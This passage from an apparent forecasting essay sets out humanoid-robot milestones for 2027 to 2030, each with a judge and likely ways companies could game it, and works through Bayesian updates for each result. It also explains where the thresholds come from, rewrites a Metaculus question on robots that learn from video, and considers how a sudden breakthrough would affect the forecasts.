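| End of 2027 | Long runs: at most 60 human interventions in 20 hours of work, split between five repetitive jobs disclosed a week ahead | A benchmark operator such as Positronic Robotics, with an outside judge | Working very slowly, or skipping awkward items |
| End of 2027 | Few examples: 140 successes in 200 attempts at 20 secret tasks, after ten demonstrations of each | University laboratories | Collecting data on likely tasks beforehand |
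| End of 2028 | Precise handling: 40 of 50 newly bought plugs, keys and puzzle pieces fitted, each within three times a person's time | A standards body | Building special grippers for common shapes |
| End of 2028 | New chores: 120 of 200 finished, with ten secret chores in each of 20 homes | A consumer organisation | Lobbying for easy chores or tidy homes |
| End of 2028 | Dishwasher: 285 of 300 loads finished, cutlery included, over 15 evenings in each of 20 homes | A consumer organisation | Getting owners to rinse and arrange the dishes first |
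| End of 2029 | Paid work: 100,000 hours in a year by one robot model, in three different jobs for five independent customers, with at most three minutes of human help per hour | An auditor who can see the customers' records | Hiding remote operators, or counting helpers as ordinary staff |
| End of 2030 | Output: factories build robots that have met the paid-work milestone at a rate of 100,000 a year | Market research firms | Counting unsold robots, or giving a weaker model the same name |

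The next table gives rough judgements of what each side should expect and how each result would change the estimate of someone who starts from even odds.

| Milestone | Chance under fast schedule | Chance under slow schedule | Belief in fast schedule after success | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Few examples | 55% | 20% | 73% | 36% |
| Precise handling | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
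| New chores | 65% | 10% | 87% | 28% |
| Dishwasher | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Paid work | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |
| Output | 35% | 3% | 92% | 40% |

People on each side should replace these percentages with their own and publish them before the results come in. They also shouldn't simply multiply the ratios, which would treat the results as independent and raise belief to 96% after successes in both precise handling and new chores. Under either schedule, a robot that can do one is more likely to be able to do the other, so the second success should count for less.

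Forecasting markets could provide a rough check on these judgements. Dai and colleagues compare a market's average price in the 24 hours before an answer becomes known with its average in the 24 hours after. If the price of Barnett's household-robot market barely moved after the new-chores result, either traders had expected it or they didn't think it mattered.

### Where the thresholds come from

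The long-run threshold is based on Tommoro's February 2026 result of 137 seconds between interventions. If failure rates halve every seven months, fast enough to reach 99.9% reliability by the end of 2030, that interval would grow to about 20 minutes by the end of 2027, or 60 interventions in 20 hours. If failure rates halve only every 17 months, there would be about 214 interventions in 20 hours. The test would allow companies 10 hours of training data for each job, roughly what Tommoro used. The robots would have to work at a quarter of human speed or faster, as Figure's did in its hour-long package test, and skipped items would count as interventions.

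For learning from few examples, each task should take a person no more than six minutes, so that ten demonstrations last at most an hour. Gao Jiyang thinks a long task could need an hour of extra training in 2027. Learning from so few demonstrations would be a large improvement on some earlier work. Rivière and Denain report that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, with a 70% success rate, and 3,000 for a messier version, with a 40% success rate. The 70% pass mark is the middle of the 60% to 80% range that Physical Intelligence reports for new tasks.

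Robots can already do some precise work with objects they have trained on. In one experiment that Rivière and Denain describe, a robot inserted four kinds of connector with 100% success, but took 27 seconds each time. Another robot, from ByteDance, got laces through eyelets 83% of the time, taking about five times as long as a person. Neither experiment showed that the robot could do the same with other objects. To meet the milestone, a robot would need a similar success rate with unfamiliar objects while taking about three times as long as a person, which is the faster end of the present range of three to five times.

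The 60% threshold for new chores is the bottom of Physical Intelligence's range, applied to chores the company didn't choose. It is still far above what the best system in RoboColosseum scored without extra training, which was at most 13% in any category.

The dishwasher test has no secret task, so it measures reliability in new kitchens more than the range of tasks a robot can do. Its 95% pass mark and its time limit of five times the human average come from Barnett's market. Over 300 loads, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would have less than a 1% chance of passing, if its failures were independent. Many people who believe the slow schedule could still expect a robot to pass this test, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

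The paid-work milestone is consistent with Shimel's prediction in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) that the humanoid era will be defined by customers who pay repeatedly for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain". Such human help is crucial to factory deployments, according to Sacra's market research report *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, because remote operators keep the assembly line moving when a robot can't.

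Three minutes of help per hour means one helper for every 20 robots. If the robots worked at 85% of human speed, as Robotera claims for its own, those 20 robots would free up 16 workers after subtracting the helper. They could also reach 100,000 hours in a year by working about 14 hours a day, which is less than the 16 hours DYNA's robots work at some sites. So a company could meet this milestone without a large factory. A robot that only folds towels would not pass, because the milestone requires three jobs. An auditor should also collect the other figures that State of AI tracks, including contract renewals, maintenance, safety and the cost of fitting robots into a workplace.

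The output threshold is 100,000 humanoids a year, half the rate that Denain and Rivière assume companies will reach by the end of 2027, but it counts only robots with a record of working unaided. A new factory usually takes ten months or more to build, so missing the threshold would be only weak evidence against the fast schedule.

### A vague question, rewritten

Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, the question about a robot under $20,000 that learns from video, stood at 74% in July 2026, perhaps partly because its criteria are vague. A complete version could read:

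Before 1 January 2030, will a robot that any adult in at least one country can order for less than $20,000 succeed in at least 70 of 100 attempts at household tasks that it has learned only from video? The price includes three years of any software or subscription the robot needs, and a three-year rental totaling less than $20,000 also counts. The judge is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or, if it declines, a university laboratory that the question's author names before forecasting opens. The judge may not take money from a robot maker for the test, and gets the robot as an ordinary customer would, without telling the manufacturer. The judge chooses five homes, writes a secret list of 100 tasks that each take an adult two to six minutes, and draws tasks at random until there are 20, four in each home. The robot first tries each task twice from a spoken instruction alone,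 and if it succeeds both times, the judge replaces the task because the robot can already do it. For each remaining task, the robot receives up to three videos of a person doing it in another home, has one hour to learn, and then makes five attempts. Nobody may control, coach or touch the robot during an attempt, which succeeds if the robot finishes the whole task within five times the average time of three adults and breaks nothing. The judge publishes uncut recordings, network records and all scores within 30 days. The question resolves "yes" if any robot passes, "no" if the judge tests at least three models and none passes, and is void if the judge tests fewer and none passes.

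The price clause is there because companies charge in different ways. 1X sells its Neo humanoid for $20,000, which is slightly too expensive to qualify, but Rivière and Denain report that it also rents Neo for $500 a month, or $18,000 over three years. The trial without video guards against hidden practice, which was the problem with Physical Intelligence's air-fryer test.

A robot with a true success rate of 60% would pass only about 2.5% of the time if its attempts were independent. The 100 scored attempts would take at most 50 hours per robot, which is practical for a laboratory. Asking the same question with deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2028 would give earlier evidence. Someone who gave the original question 74% could reasonably give this one much less without changing their mind about robots.

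### If progress comes in one jump

A believer in the fast schedule could reply that robots may miss every milestone in 2027 and 2028 and still arrive by 2030, because a single breakthrough could solve most of the remaining problems at once. Sudden improvements do happen, as when GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.5 at controlling robots. Anthropic tested another possible route by having general AI models supervise a VLA. The VLA lost most of its performance under earlier models but kept most of it under the best ones, which also helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. If better supervisors helped with most tasks, existing robots might improve quickly without new hardware.

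Someone who expects a late jump has good reason to change the probabilities. They might give companies only a 25% chance of meeting a 2027 milestone under the fast schedule, compared with 10% under the slow one. A miss would then lower their confidence in the fast schedule only from 50% to about 45%.

But even someone who expects a breakthrough has to become less confident as time runs out. Suppose a breakthrough has a 15% chance of coming in any given year, starting in 2027, and that robots would quickly become capable after it. The chance that it comes by the end of 2030 is 48%. If it hasn't come by the end of 2028, the chance for the remaining two years is only 28%. To stay at 48%, the forecaster would need a reason to raise the yearly chance to about 28%. Forecasters who expect a breakthrough should also say so in advance. If they give a milestone a 60% chance and bring up breakthroughs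 only after companies miss it, they are avoiding the update they had agreed to.

A breakthrough would affect some milestones sooner than others. Better software could raise scores on precise handling within weeks, but recording a year of paid work takes a year. Widespread adoption can take much longer. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a journalist recalls seeing Starship's delivery robots on a university campus six years earlier and writing that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. If a breakthrough came in 2029, we would therefore learn very little from a missed output milestone in 2030.

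Testers can reduce the problem by running the cheaper tests every six months and publishing the scores, along with an older policy's scores on the same tasks. Suppose robots fitted 5 of the 50 unfamiliar objects at the end of 2027, 6 in mid-2028 and 35 that December. They would have missed the milestone, but the jump would be good evidence for the fast schedule. If they fitted 5, 6 and 7 instead, anyone still expecting general-purpose robots by 2030 would be relying on a breakthrough that hadn't yet shown up in the scores.
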